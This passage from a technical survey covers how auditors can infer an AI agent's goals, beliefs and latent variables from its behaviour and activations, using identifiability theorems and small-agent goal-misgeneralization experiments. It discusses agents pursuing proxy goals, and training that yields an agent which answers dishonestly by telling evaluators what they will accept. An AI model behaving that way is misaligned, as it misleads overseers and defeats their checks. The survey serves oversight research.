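Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. They model an agent as a reward function and a "planner", a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner includes the agent's false beliefs, biases and mistakes. For any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function, because a planner can output the same policy whatever reward function it receives.

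Observing the agent in more environments doesn't help, because the same trick works in all of them. It may not help even if the auditor rules out such strange planners and assumes the agent plans perfectly from possibly false beliefs. In the earlier example with 100 states and 4 actions, the policy provides 300 independent numbers, while beliefs about how actions change states consist of 39,600 (99 for each of the 400 state-action pairs). If those beliefs could differ freely between environments, each new environment would add far more unknowns than evidence. In the treatment example, the second environment was informative because the agent held the same false belief about A in both environments.

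Armstrong and Mindermann find that preferring the simplest explanation does not rule out absurd ones. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that outputs the planner and the reward function. In one of the simplest explanations, the agent wants nothing and its planner produces the same behavior whatever the reward function is. In another, the agent gets a reward of 1 for whatever it does at each moment and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward. Programs for these explanations are only slightly longer than a program for the policy itself. No explanation can be much shorter than that, because applying the planner to the reward function reproduces the policy. A sensible explanation also has to specify which actions were mistakes, so it is probably longer.

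Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't even determine whether the agent wants an outcome or wants to avoid it. Reversing the sign of the reward function and making the planner minimize instead of maximize leaves the behavior and the length of the program almost unchanged. These results are partly informal, since program length depends on the programming language, and one could design a language in which the true explanation is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue only that the results hold for reasonable languages.

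Armstrong and Mindermann had human behavior in mind, and an auditor of a trained network is in a better position. The auditor may know how the agent was trained, for example, and training for high reward is unlikely to produce a planner that minimizes it. But this knowledge is an assumption about the planner that doesn't come from the agent's behavior, and they conclude that every such inference needs an assumption of this kind.

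### Inferring beliefs when the goal is known

An auditor who knows the agent's goal can infer a great deal about its beliefs from its choices. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, study an agent that makes a single decision in an environment described by a causal model. The model consists of a graph of which variables directly affect which others, and the probability of each variable's values given its direct causes. A known utility function (the reward function for this one decision) scores the result.

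The auditor observes the agent under a wide family of interventions. Each one changes how a variable is set, for instance by fixing its value, flipping it or hiding it from the agent. The auditor can also choose among interventions at random with known probabilities. The agent knows which intervention is in force, and its regret is the expected utility it loses compared with the best possible policy under that intervention. Richens and Everitt prove that if regret is zero under every intervention, the agent's policies determine the entire causal model of the variables that affect utility, directly or indirectly. If regret is at most $\delta$, the policies determine an approximate model, which may omit weak causal links. Its error grows in proportion to $\delta$ when $\delta$ is small. The only exceptions to the theorem require exact coincidences in the probabilities or utilities.

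The proof uses switch points, as in the treatment example. Suppose an agent reports whether a water pipe has burst, without seeing it, and gets utility 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The auditor makes the pipe freeze overnight, and the agent reports a burst. The auditor then arranges that, with probability $1-q$, someone protects the pipe so that it cannot burst. If the agent believes that frost bursts an unprotected pipe 60% of the time, it puts the probability of a burst at $0.6q$. It switches to reporting an intact pipe when $0.6q$ falls below one half, at $q \approx 0.83$. The auditor observes the switch and computes the agent's belief as $0.5/0.83 \approx 0.6$.

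On nights without frost, the agent reports an intact pipe, so the auditor instead breaks the pipe with probability $1-q$. A switch at $q \approx 0.56$ implies that the agent puts the probability of a burst without frost at 10%. This differs from its probability of a burst with frost, so the agent believes that frost affects whether the pipe bursts.

In general, let $\Delta_1$ be the expected advantage of the agent's original decision over the alternative under the first intervention. The second intervention fixes every variable in a way that makes the alternative better, so the auditor can read the original decision's (negative) advantage there, $\Delta_2$, directly from the utility function. Under the mixture, the advantage is $q\Delta_1 + (1-q)\Delta_2$. It is zero at the switch point $q^*$, which gives

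$$\Delta_1 = -\frac{1-q^*}{q^*}\,\Delta_2.$$

$\Delta_1$ is also an average of known utility differences, weighted by the unknown probabilities, so the auditor can solve for those probabilities. Richens and Everitt start with the variables that affect utility directly and then work back to their causes.

The calculation goes wrong if the auditor assumes the wrong utility function. Suppose the agent values a correct report of a burst twice as much as a correct report of no burst. It then switches when the probability of a burst falls below one third, at $q \approx 0.56$, and the auditor infers a belief of 90% instead of 60%. If the true belief were 70%, the auditor would infer an impossible 105% and notice the error, but 90% is a possible belief, so the error goes unnoticed. The auditor could guard against this by first testing the agent on a pipe whose state is set by a coin of known bias.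 Regardless of its beliefs about frost, an agent that values both kinds of correct report equally would switch when the probability of a burst is 50%, and one that values burst reports double would switch at 33%.

The theorem is also of limited use in an audit because it assumes a known utility function. It describes what an agent must have learned if it has low regret for the intended utility under all these interventions. Such an agent has not misgeneralized in any of them, so the theorem doesn't help an auditor discover that an agent has some other goal.

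### How many experiments it takes

The theorem assumes that the auditor can observe the agent's exact policy under as many interventions as needed, but real experiments return only individual choices. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, poses the more realistic version as an open problem. It assumes that all variables are binary, the utility function is known, the agent's regret is at most $\delta$, and each experiment returns one action sampled from the agent's policy. The problem is to find how many experiments are needed to determine the graph, and the probabilities to within $\eta$, and how that number depends on $\delta$. Levine suggests starting with two-variable models, where the set of causal models consistent with the behavior can be computed exactly.

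Richens and Everitt's algorithm draws $q$ at random many times and estimates the switch point from the share of draws in which the agent makes each decision. In the pipe example, where the switch point is 0.83, a standard error of 0.01 takes about 1,400 draws. Testing each of ten binary variables under every setting of the other nine would mean estimating 5,120 switch points, or about seven million draws at that precision. That may be feasible for a small agent in a fast simulator, but not for an agent that is expensive to run.

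More draws do not reduce the error that comes from regret. An agent with regret of up to 0.05 may give either report when the probability of a burst is between 47.5% and 52.5%, because the wrong report there adds at most 0.05 to its regret. Its switch point can therefore lie anywhere from about 0.79 to 0.875, and the auditor's estimate of the 60% belief can lie anywhere from 57% to 63%. An answer to Levine's question has to include a lower bound of this kind on $\eta$.

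### Many goals in one environment

Richens and Everitt's theorem doesn't cover decisions that change the variables on which utility depends, so it leaves out agents such as the one in CoinRun, whose every move changes what it faces next. According to Friedl and colleagues, later work by Ceriscioli and Mohan partly extends the theorem to such decisions. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) covers agents that act over many steps, but the environment stays fixed and the goal varies instead. The agent sees the whole state of the environment and receives an instruction, such as to reach one state and then another. The environment has finitely many states, each reachable from every other, and its transition probabilities don't change.

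The method gives the agent a choice between two incompatible goals. Suppose a door opens with some unknown probability each time the agent pushes it. The agent can aim for either at most $k$ openings in 100 pushes or more than $k$, and the auditor requires a different first move for each goal, so the first move shows which result the agent expects. As $k$ rises, the agent switches from "more than $k$" to "at most $k$" when $k$ is near 100 times the probability that the door opens.

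Let $n$ be the maximum number of subgoals in a sequence, and suppose that the agent achieves every goal at least $1-\delta$ times as often as the best possible agent. Richens and colleagues prove that its policy determines each transition probability $P$ with an error of at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For $P = 0.5$, this error bound is 0.1 for a perfect agent with sequences of 51 subgoals, and also for an agent that, with sequences of 501, succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible agent. An agent can therefore fail most of the time and still reveal an accurate model, provided it manages long tasks. But if the agent is competent only at goals that concern the next step, its behavior reveals no bound on any transition probability.

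Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, using agents trained on different amounts of experience. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption that agents are competent at every goal. The average error of the recovered model still fell roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ was the longest sequence that an agent handled well on average. The assumption is therefore probably stronger than necessary, at least in simple environments.

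The recovered model describes the real environment, because the theorem assumes that the agent is good at achieving goals there. An auditor with a simulator already has such a model and would rather know what the agent believes. Richens and colleagues show that the same method recovers the agent's own model, accurate or not, if its choices are nearly optimal according to that model. Because the auditor supplies the goal, the method requires less than Leonard Savage's classical theorem, which derives both a utility function and beliefs from an agent's choices but needs a full ranking of all possible actions and strict rationality. If the agent pursues a different goal, the auditor will misread its preferences as beliefs. For example, if one of the two first moves leads to a room the agent likes, the agent will seem to have odd expectations about the door. The CoinRun agent takes no instructions,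 so an auditor could not apply the method to it.

Varying the goal also reveals less than varying the environment. Suppose a lamp and a fan always come on in the same step. An agent that knows only this can reach any combination of states, but it can't predict the effect of removing the lamp unless it also knows whether the lamp's circuit drives the fan. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to changed environments takes strictly more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals in a fixed one.

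Their theorem leaves open what an agent must know if it sees only part of the state. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) extends this line of results to decisions under uncertainty. Competence under partial observability requires at least some memory. If a corridor looks the same whichever of two levers the agent pulled earlier, but each lever requires a different turn, an agent that reliably turns correctly must have stored some information about which lever it pulled. An auditor who watches the turns can infer that this memory exists, but not how the network stores it.

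### What an agent's value estimates add

Some agents also compute explicit estimates of how much reward each action will bring. If an auditor can read these estimates for many goals with known rewards, finding the agent's beliefs becomes a problem in linear algebra. For goal $g$, let $Q_g(s,a)$ be the agent's estimate for action $a$ in state $s$, and let $V_g(s')$ be its estimate for the best action in state $s'$. If the estimates are consistent with each other, then

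$$Q_g(s,a) - r_g(s,a) = \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s'|s,a)\,V_g(s').$$

If the auditor knows the rewards and the agent's value estimates, the only unknowns in the Bellman equations are the transition probabilities $T(s'|s,a)$. Each goal adds one equation for each state and action, so with 20 states, 20 goals are enough if their value functions are linearly independent. The solution is the transition model implied by the agent's estimates, even if that model is wrong. But if the auditor doesn't know the rewards, any transition probabilities fit, because for each goal some reward function satisfies the equations. Knowing the agent's value estimates therefore doesn't remove the ambiguity between its beliefs and its goals.

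None of these results shows where in a network the model is, or whether the network uses a model to plan. The two extraction theorems concern only the policy, so a lookup table with the same policy would yield the same model. A network may contain more information about its environment than its policy reveals, for instance if it plans badly. Richens and colleagues note that methods that read activations might find this information when theirs would not.

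### Predicting behavior without knowing the beliefs

An auditor may not need the agent's exact beliefs if every plausible set of beliefs leads to the same decision. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, work out when this happens. Their agent maximizes a known utility according to some causal model. They assume the agent is "grounded", meaning that its beliefs about the effects of its decisions are correct in the training environment. They then ask whether an auditor with data on the results of every decision in that environment can rule out at least one decision in a new one.

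One of their examples is a medical AI that chooses between two drugs, X and Y. In training, 40% of patients have high blood pressure. All of these patients recover with X, and half recover with Y. The AI then has to treat patients who also take another medicine, which gives everyone high blood pressure. The other 60% of the training patients had low blood pressure, so the data don't show how they would respond to either drug if it were high. The share of the new patients who recover could therefore be anywhere from 40% to 100% with X and from 20% to 80% with Y. The AI may believe that X is better by as much as 80 percentage points or worse by as much as 40, so the auditor cannot tell which drug it will choose.

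With the same recovery rates, the auditor could rule out Y if more than two thirds of the training patients had high blood pressure. Bellot and colleagues also prove that the bounds become tighter if the agent is grounded in several environments in which different variables have been fixed. But if the agent learns only that something about a variable has changed, and not how, the auditor can't rule anything out, however much data they have.

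In CoinRun, the coin was never in the middle of a training level, so grounding does not constrain what the agent believes would happen with a coin there. Even an auditor who knew that the agent wanted the coin could not prove that it would go for one in the middle. An agent's beliefs probably carry over to some extent from familiar situations to similar ones, but the bounds do not account for this. Bellot and colleagues show that assumptions about causal structure can narrow the bounds.

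They also consider an agent with a proxy goal, such as a medical AI that pursues its own notion of health. Suppose that when the official measure indicates health, the AI's notion agrees at least 90% of the time. The AI's preference for X over Y could then be anywhere from −64 to +82 percentage points, compared with −40 to +80 when the auditor knows the goal. If the auditor knows nothing about how the two notions are related, the range is −100 to +100. The 90% figure is an assumption about the AI's goal, and the auditor would need evidence for it other than the observed recoveries.

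### Asking the agent, and whether training is indifferent

An auditor could also ask the agent what it believes. An honest answer would distinguish the two agents in the treatment example, since one believes that A cures 60% of patients with the factor and the other knows that it cures 80%. But developers have to train an agent to answer honestly, and Friedl and colleagues prove that this training can give it the wrong goal.

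The argument rests on a lemma about goal-environment ambiguity, in which the intended goal and a proxy have the same optimal policies throughout training. Suppose that in some other environment every optimal policy for the proxy is very bad for the intended goal, and that training may produce any agent that behaves optimally in the training environments. An agent that pursues the proxy optimally everywhere also behaves optimally for the intended goal in training, so training may produce it. In the other environment, this agent remains fully competent but does very badly by the intended goal, which is goal misgeneralization. The proof does not depend on the number of training environments.

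For honesty, the intended goal is to report what the agent considers most likely to be true, and the proxy is to report what the evaluator will accept as true. Friedl and colleagues give the example of an agent that learns to judge whether code is correct from labels provided by a human engineer. If the engineer's mistakes in training follow a pattern that the agent can learn, every agent that performs optimally in training reproduces those mistakes and so answers dishonestly. Even if the engineer makes no mistakes in training, the two goals lead to different answers on code with bugs too subtle for the engineer to find, and by the lemma, training may produce an agent that predicts the engineer's verdict. Developers could plant subtle bugs and reward the agent for reporting them. This would distinguish the goals for bugs like the planted ones, but the ambiguity could remain for kinds of bug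 that the developers can't recognize.

The lemma assumes that training is indifferent between capable agents, which Friedl and colleagues define to mean that, for all the developers know, training could produce any of them. Much real training probably is indifferent in this sense, because a developer who knows that training favors some goals, but not which ones, still can't rule out the proxy. The assumption would almost certainly be false as a description of how networks learn. A given network architecture and training algorithm make some policies much easier to reach than others, and experiments on small agents find that training produces some goals more often than others.

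A known preference in training helps only if it favors the intended goal. In CoinRun, training seems to have favored running to the right, which was worse than having no preference between the goals. The lemma also does not give the probability of the bad outcome. It applies equally to a training method that produces the wrong goal once in a million runs and to one that produces it every time.

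## Recovering latent variables from data gathered in several environments

An auditor who can read a network's activations can look for the variables that represent the agent's goal, as well as inferring the goal from behavior. Causal representation learning is the study of when data determine the latent variables that generated them and the causal relations among those variables. Most theorems in the field require data from several environments, but they differ in how many they require and in what has to change between them.

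The basic model has $d$ latent variables $z_1, \dots, z_d$, such as the positions of a coin and an enemy. A mixing function $g$ turns them into observations $x = g(z)$, such as the pixels on a screen. The observer sees $x$ but knows neither $z$ nor $g$. Environments differ in how the latents vary, but $g$ is the same in all of them.

### An example with Gaussian latents

Suppose a linear function $g$ mixes two independent latents, $z_1$ and $z_2$, each Gaussian with variance 1. Then $u_1 = (z_1 + z_2)/\sqrt{2}$ and $u_2 = (z_1 - z_2)/\sqrt{2}$ are also independent Gaussians with variance 1. A mixing function that turns $u$ back into $z$ and then applies $g$ produces exactly the same observations, so no amount of data from this environment can show whether the latents are the two positions or their sum and difference. A plot of $z_1$ against $z_2$ shows a round cloud, which looks the same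 after any rotation.

In a second environment, the variances are 4 and 1, so the cloud is an ellipse. There, $u_1$ and $u_2$ both have variance 2.5, and their covariance is 1.5. An observer who assumes that the true latents are independent in both environments can therefore reject $u_1$ and $u_2$. A rotation by an angle $\theta$ produces a covariance of size $1.5\,|\sin 2\theta|$, which is zero only at multiples of 90 degrees. Those rotations only swap the latents or flip their signs, so the two environments together fix the latents up to order and sign.

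With three latents, a second environment may not be enough. If the variances go from 1, 1, 1 to 4, 1, 1, the cloud becomes longer in one direction but stays round in the other two, so the observer can still rotate $z_2$ and $z_3$ into each other. Adding environments with variances 9, 1, 1 and 100, 1, 1 does not remove this ambiguity, whereas a single second environment with variances 4, 2, 1 would identify all three latents. The number of environments matters less than whether the latents' variances change differently from one another across them.

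The observer can check this condition from the data when there are as many observed quantities as latents. If $\Sigma_1$ and $\Sigma_2$ are the covariance matrices of the observations in the two environments, the eigenvalues of $\Sigma_2 \Sigma_1^{-1}$ are the ratios by which the latents' variances changed. If the ratios are all distinct, the eigenvectors give the mixing function, up to order and scale. If a ratio repeats, as in 4, 1, 1, the two latents that share it remain mixed.

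### Nonlinear mixing

Pierre Comon showed in 1994 that one environment can be enough to recover non-Gaussian latents when the mixing is linear, because rotating most distributions changes their shape. Non-Gaussianity is no longer enough when the mixing is nonlinear. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) prove in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that, for any two or more independent latents with a probability density, infinitely many alternative sets fit the observations equally well, and every latent in each alternative set depends on all the original ones. One can construct such a set by stretching each latent until it is Gaussian, rotating, and then undoing the stretch.

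Locatello and colleagues also tested whether existing methods recover the right latents anyway. They trained more than 12,000 models on seven sets of images with known latents, such as an object's shape and position, using six methods that had no access to those latents. The random seed and the method's settings mattered more than the choice of method, and they found no way to pick out the good models without the true values of the latents. The task may still be possible in practice. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) adds that real data may have structure the theorem ignores, which could lead some models to the true latents. But that is a further assumption, much like the assumptions about planning that Armstrong and Mindermann found unavoidable in inferring goals.

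Data from several labeled environments can replace some of these assumptions. *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues, 2019) assumes that the observer knows which environment each observation came from, and that the latents are independent within each environment. Each latent's distribution must belong to a family described by $k$ statistics. For a Gaussian whose mean and variance both change, $k = 2$ and the statistics are $z$ and $z^2$. The mixing function can be any one-to-one function.

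The theorem requires $nk + 1$ environments for $n$ latents. The reason is easiest to see without noise. Comparing the probability density of an observation in environment $e$ with its density in a baseline environment 0 cancels everything that depends on the mixing function alone, and leaves

$$\log \frac{p_e(x)}{p_0(x)} = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \big(\lambda_{ij}(e) - \lambda_{ij}(0)\big)\, T_{ij}(z_i) + c_e.$$

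Here $T_{ij}$ is the $j$-th statistic of latent $i$, $\lambda_{ij}(e)$ is its weight in environment $e$, and $c_e$ is a constant. The observer can estimate the left side from data. Each environment beyond the baseline supplies one such equation, and there are $nk$ unknown statistics. Ten latents with changing means and variances therefore require 21 environments.

The environments must also differ in ways that make the equations linearly independent. For two latents in three environments, variances of (1, 1), (4, 1) and (1, 4) satisfy this condition, but variances of (1, 1), (4, 1) and (9, 1) do not.

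Since the observer doesn't know the weights, the equations determine the statistics only up to a linear transformation. Khemakhem and colleagues prove that in most cases the observer can still recover each latent up to reordering and a possibly nonlinear rescaling. One exception is a set of Gaussian latents whose means shift while their variances stay fixed, because the observer can rotate the latents and their means together without changing the fit to the data.

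In a simulation with five latents and 40 environments, Khemakhem and colleagues' method produced estimates with an average correlation above 0.95 with the true latents, while three standard methods that ignored the environment labels failed. Their theorem does not cover discrete observations such as text. They first claimed in the published paper that it did, but later found an error in that part of the proof and withdrew the claim.

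### Latents that affect one another

Latents are often dependent even within one environment. For example, if a game places the coin near the wall, the coin's position depends on the wall's. Suppose the coin's position is $z_2 = z_1 + e$, where $z_1$ is the wall's position and $e$ is independent noise. An observer with data from this environment alone could take $z_1$ and $e$ as the latents and conclude that neither affects the other. *Linear Causal Disentanglement via Interventions* (Squires, Seigal and colleagues, 2022) shows that such a solution with independent latents always exists in a linear model.

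Interventions can distinguish between models that otherwise fit the data equally well. A perfect intervention sets a latent without regard to its usual causes, for instance by placing the coin at random. Squires and colleagues prove that in the worst case, recovering a linear model takes at least one intervention per latent, in addition to data without interventions. Ten latents can therefore require ten interventions, but nine would be enough if the observer could see the latents directly. Buchholz, Rajendran and colleagues prove in *Learning Linear Causal Representations from Interventions under General Nonlinear Mixing* (2023) that one perfect intervention per latent is also sufficient when the mixing is nonlinear, as long as the latents affect one another linearly.

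The number of environments needed can stay the same even when latents outnumber observed quantities. *Linear causal disentanglement via higher-order cumulants* (2024) proves this for linear mixing and non-Gaussian noise. Covariances are not enough in that case, so the observer has to use higher-order cumulants. The result may be useful for neural networks, which can encode more variables than they have neurons.

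It is hard to change one latent at a time without knowing what the latents are. In *Learning Causal Representations from General Environments*, Jin and Syrgkanis (2023) therefore allow all the causal effects to change at once, in any way, as long as the causal graph is the same in every environment. They assume linear mixing, linear effects, and noise terms with different distributions, at most one of which is Gaussian. Under these assumptions, $d$ environments are enough to recover the graph exactly, provided the effect strengths vary in enough directions.

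The latents themselves can remain partly mixed. In the coin and wall example, suppose the strength of the effect varies, so that $z_2 = w z_1 + e$ with $w = 1$ in one environment and $w = 0.5$ in another. The blend $u_2 = z_2 + 3z_1$ can replace the coin's position, $z_2$, because it equals $4z_1 + e$ in the first environment and $3.5z_1 + e$ in the second, which fits the same causal graph with different coefficients. More environments with other values of $w$ would not help. An auditor trying to learn whether an agent tracks the coin or the wall might therefore recover a variable that combines the two.

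Jin and Syrgkanis call this the surrounded-node ambiguity. It arises whenever a direct cause of a latent also directly affects everything the latent affects, and they prove it is unavoidable in their setting. If the observer knows that the coin's position is random in some environment, the ambiguity disappears, because $z_2$ is then independent of the wall but $u_2$ is not.

An environment where everything changes is more informative than one where a single latent changes slightly. Jin and Syrgkanis prove that reaching the same result with "soft" interventions, which alter how a latent's causes affect it without removing those effects, can take on the order of $d^2$ interventions instead of $d$. A latent with nine direct causes has nine effects to disentangle, and changes to other latents don't help disentangle them. In simulations with 5, 8 and 10 latents, their algorithm recovered the exact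 graph in about 80% of models, using as many environments as latents.

### Changing several latents at once

Far fewer environments are enough if each one holds many latents constant at once. In *Beyond identifiability*, Lee, Jin and Aragam (2026) prove that a number of environments proportional to $\log d$ can identify $d$ latents, even if the observer doesn't know which latents are held constant in which environment. They assume linear mixing and linear effects among the latents.

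The logarithm arises because each latent has its own pattern of being on and off. Four environments provide enough patterns for six latents:

| Latent | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Environment 3 | Environment 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | on | on | off | off |
| B | on | off | on | off |
| C | on | off | off | on |
| D | off | on | on | off |
| E | off | on | off | on |
| F | off | off | on | on |

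When a latent is off, the observations do not vary in the direction it controls. In environment 1 they vary only in the directions of A, B and C, and in environment 2 only in those of A, D and E. The only direction common to both is A's. The observer can isolate the other latents in the same way.

For every pair of latents, each has to be on in some environment where the other is off. Merely having different patterns isn't enough, because if B were on in every environment where A is on, the observer could never separate A from B. With this restriction, the largest number of latents that $K$ environments can separate is the number of ways to choose half of the environments (rounding down if $K$ is odd). Ten environments can separate 252 latents, and 13 are enough for 1,000. The patterns can also be random. If an experimenter switches each of 1,000 latents off at random half the time, 59 environments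 give at least a 95% chance of separating them all.

To recover the causal graph as well, Lee and colleagues need additional data, collected without interventions at two noise levels. The ratio between the two noise variances must be different for every latent, a condition that the variances 4, 1, 1 violated in the Gaussian example. In general, no method can use fewer than order $\log d$ interventions, even when the observer sees the latents and knows which ones each intervention changes.

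These assumptions are hard for an auditor to meet. Pixels are not a linear function of the positions of objects, and many latents can't be switched off. In a game, the auditor can remove enemies or hold the coin in one place, but can't remove the agent's distance from the wall while keeping both the agent and the wall.

### From the world's latents to the agent's variables

These theorems recover the variables that generated the data, but an auditor wants to know which variables the agent uses. If the agent runs in a simulator, the auditor usually knows the world's variables already, since the program stores where the coin is. One way to apply the theorems is to treat the network's activations as the observations. The network does not change during an audit, so the function from the world's latents to the activations stays the same across test environments, as the theorems require. (If the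 network has a memory, the latents must include what happened earlier.)

The theorems would be most useful for finding variables that the auditor hasn't thought of. To check whether a network tracks the coin, the auditor can compare the activations with the coin's known position. A variable missing from the auditor's list, such as the distance to the tall wall at the end of a CoinRun level, could turn up as an unnamed latent. But this works only if the test environments varied it independently of the other variables, which would happen only by luck if the auditor hadn't thought of it.

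Even a perfectly recovered latent variable is evidence about the agent's goal only if the network retains that variable and the goal depends on it. For findings about one network to carry over to another, the two networks must also encode the variable in similar ways.

### Latents that a network may discard

Training for reward does not require a network to represent a latent that never affects reward. Suppose the background color in a game varies at random and has no effect on anything else. Two networks choose the same actions, but one encodes the color and the other produces the same activations whatever the color is. Both earn the same reward on every level, so training does not favor the network that encodes the color. No analysis can recover the color from the other network's activations. That network's function from latents to activations is not one-to-one, which violates an assumption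 that Khemakhem and colleagues, Jin and Syrgkanis, and Lee and colleagues all make.

A network may still encode the color, because the reward doesn't penalize this. Training the network to predict its next observation as well would encourage it to encode the color.

A latent that affects reward can also be missing from the activations if another latent always predicts it. For example, a CoinRun network that tracked only the wall could earn the full reward in training. If the activations contain no information about the coin's position, even on levels where it varies, the auditor can conclude that the agent isn't using that position to navigate, but can't tell what it uses instead.

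Richens and Everitt's theorem is the best theoretical support for the premise that a network retains the latent variables, but it guarantees nothing about agents trained in a narrow range of environments or about variables that don't affect utility.

The same limit applies to reward models, the networks that developers use to train language models by predicting how people would rate an answer. In *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) study ratings from several people who each care about some of the latents. They want to recover the latents that everyone's ratings should reflect, such as accuracy, and leave out spurious ones, such as length. They point out that a latent all the raters ignore is generally impossible to recover. If every rater prefers longer answers, the data also cannot show that length is spurious.

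### Latents that the goal depends on

A network can also encode a variable without using it. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, give conditions under which a learned representation contains exactly the variables that a reward depends on. In their model, an answer mixes reward-relevant latents $z^c$, such as correctness, with spurious latents $z^{nc}$, such as length. Environments change how the spurious latents are distributed, but not how the reward depends on $z^c$. The theorem has three main assumptions:

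- Any event that depends on the spurious latents has a different probability in at least two environments.
- The learned representation has the same distribution in every environment.
- The representation contains enough information to predict the reward, and $z^c$ contains no more than is necessary for that.

The proof has two steps. First, if the representation depended on length, some event in it would too, and by the first assumption the probability of that event would change between two environments. This would contradict the second assumption, so the representation can depend only on $z^c$. Second, if the representation gave the same output for two values of $z^c$, it would be a coarser summary that still predicted the reward, and $z^c$ would contain more than necessary. The representation therefore determines $z^c$ up to a one-to-one transformation.

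The first assumption is stronger than it looks. Suppose that answer length is independent of correctness and Gaussian, with the same spread in two environments but a mean of 200 words in one and 300 in the other. The distance of an answer's length from 250 words then has the same distribution in both. A representation that contained correctness and this distance would satisfy the second assumption while still carrying information about length. A third environment with a mean of 400 words would rule out this representation. But for any finite number of environments, some feature of a continuous quantity, perhaps a very contrived one, has the same distribution in all of them. The first assumption therefore strictly fails for continuous spurious latents unless there are infinitely many environments, and a practical version would have to exclude contrived representations. CoinRun's training levels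 violate the assumption more simply, because the coin is always at the right-hand end.

The second assumption is about the representation after training, and the theorem does not show that training will produce a representation that satisfies it. Yang and colleagues' training method never compares environments. It splits the representation into two parts, predicts the reward from one, and discourages the other from containing information about the reward.

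They also tested directly whether the reward model uses the right variable, by changing only the final answer in solutions to mathematics problems. When they replaced a correct answer with a wrong one, the improved model's predicted reward fell in 86.1% of cases, compared with 65.0% for an ordinary reward model. This is better evidence than the theorem that the model uses correctness, because the edit changes correctness and leaves length and style almost untouched. In the remaining 13.9% of cases, even the improved model did not lower its predicted reward, although correctness is the variable that matters most.

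The theorem is also difficult to apply to an agent because an auditor does not observe what the agent is pursuing, whereas Yang and colleagues have data on the reward itself, in the form of human preferences. The auditor could use the agent's choices in place of those preferences, but a variable can affect choices without being part of the goal, as enemies do when an agent wants the coin but still has to attend to them.

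### Whether different networks encode latents alike

If two networks encoded the same latent in unrelated ways, an auditor would have to interpret each one from scratch. Ng and colleagues give conditions under which the encodings must be similar. Suppose each rater's reward is a weighted sum of $n$ latents, and collect the weights in a matrix $W$ with one row per rater. If a network predicts the same rewards from its own representation $\hat z$ with weights $\hat W$, then $Wz = \hat W \hat z$. If $W$ has $n$ linearly independent rows, we can solve this equation for $z$, which makes the true latents a linear function of the network's representation. If two networks both predict these rewards from representations of size $n$, their representations can therefore differ only by a linear transformation.

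Suppose the two latents are accuracy and politeness. A rater who weighs them equally reveals only their sum, but a second rater who cares only about accuracy adds an independent measurement, so the two ratings together contain the information in both latents. By the same reasoning, a network trained on many different tasks should have a more predictable representation than one trained on a single task. The recovered latents can still be linear mixtures of accuracy and politeness, so the auditor needs more information to separate them. The theorem also assumes that the rewards are linear in the latents, which is unlikely to hold for an agent's total reward in a game.

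Wentworth and Lorell, in *Natural Latents*, derive a different kind of guarantee. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two parts of their observations, $X_1$ and $X_2$, but may explain them with different latents. Each agent's latent must account for everything the two parts have in common, so that they are independent given the latent. Alice's latent is "natural" if it can also be determined from either part alone. The standard example is the temperature of a gas in equilibrium. It can be estimated accurately from either of two distant portions of the gas, and once it is known, the details of one portion reveal almost nothing about the other.

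Wentworth and Lorell prove that if Alice's latent is natural, any latent Bob uses determines it. Bob's latent must contain all the information that $X_1$ and $X_2$ share, which includes Alice's latent because one can read it from either part alone. Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse, that only natural latents have this guarantee. Bob could use $X_1$ or $X_2$ as his latent, so Alice's latent must be a function of each. Both results hold approximately when the conditions hold approximately.

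Many latents, such as the bias of a coin, can be recovered only approximately from any finite set of observations. Wentworth and Lorell thought they had proved that wherever such a "stochastic" natural latent exists, a deterministic one exists too, but they later found a fatal flaw in the proof, so the question remains open.

The guarantee applies to agents that model their observations, which a network trained only for reward may not do. Suppose two frames of a game both show a coin that stays in place. A network whose latent explains everything the frames have in common must encode the coin's position, since either frame reveals it. But a CoinRun agent can earn its reward without predicting frames, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that it encodes the coin's position. A language model, which learns by predicting text, comes closer to meeting the condition. Even if a model meets it, the theorem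 shows only that the model's latent determines the natural one, possibly through a very complicated function. It doesn't show where in the network to look.

Wentworth and Lorell also cite empirical evidence that networks largely converge on similar representations. Engineers have successfully merged separately trained networks, for example, or grafted parts of one onto another. Such convergence would help an auditor reuse tools for reading activations, but it would not show that the networks have the same goal. Two CoinRun agents could encode the coin and the wall identically while one steers toward the coin and the other toward the wall.

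## Experiments on how varied training shapes the goals of small agents

Identifiability theorems show which goals an auditor could tell apart. They don't predict which goal a network will learn, so researchers have studied this by training small agents in simple games, varying the training levels, and testing the agents on levels where the candidate goals conflict.

### Coins, cheese and keys

Langosco and colleagues ran the first such experiments, using games adapted from Procgen, a suite whose levels a program generates at random. They repeated each experiment with ten random seeds (a seed fixes the random choices in a training run), and the agents behaved consistently. They then trained CoinRun agents, randomizing the coin's position in 0 to 20% of the training levels. Doing so in just 2% of levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralization, and higher shares reduced it further. They also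 calculated how often a policy that ignored the coin would miss it. Even agents that had never seen a misplaced coin in training missed it somewhat less often, so they may have been slightly drawn to coins.

A proxy goal can survive a little variety in training, even when the training levels distinguish it from the intended goal. Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent in a maze game for reaching cheese that always lay in the top right corner, and the trained agent went to that corner wherever the cheese was. They then let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around the corner and enlarged the region step by step. The agents got better at finding cheese elsewhere, but kept using location as a cue until the region was quite large. By then, going to the corner no longer earned the full reward in training.

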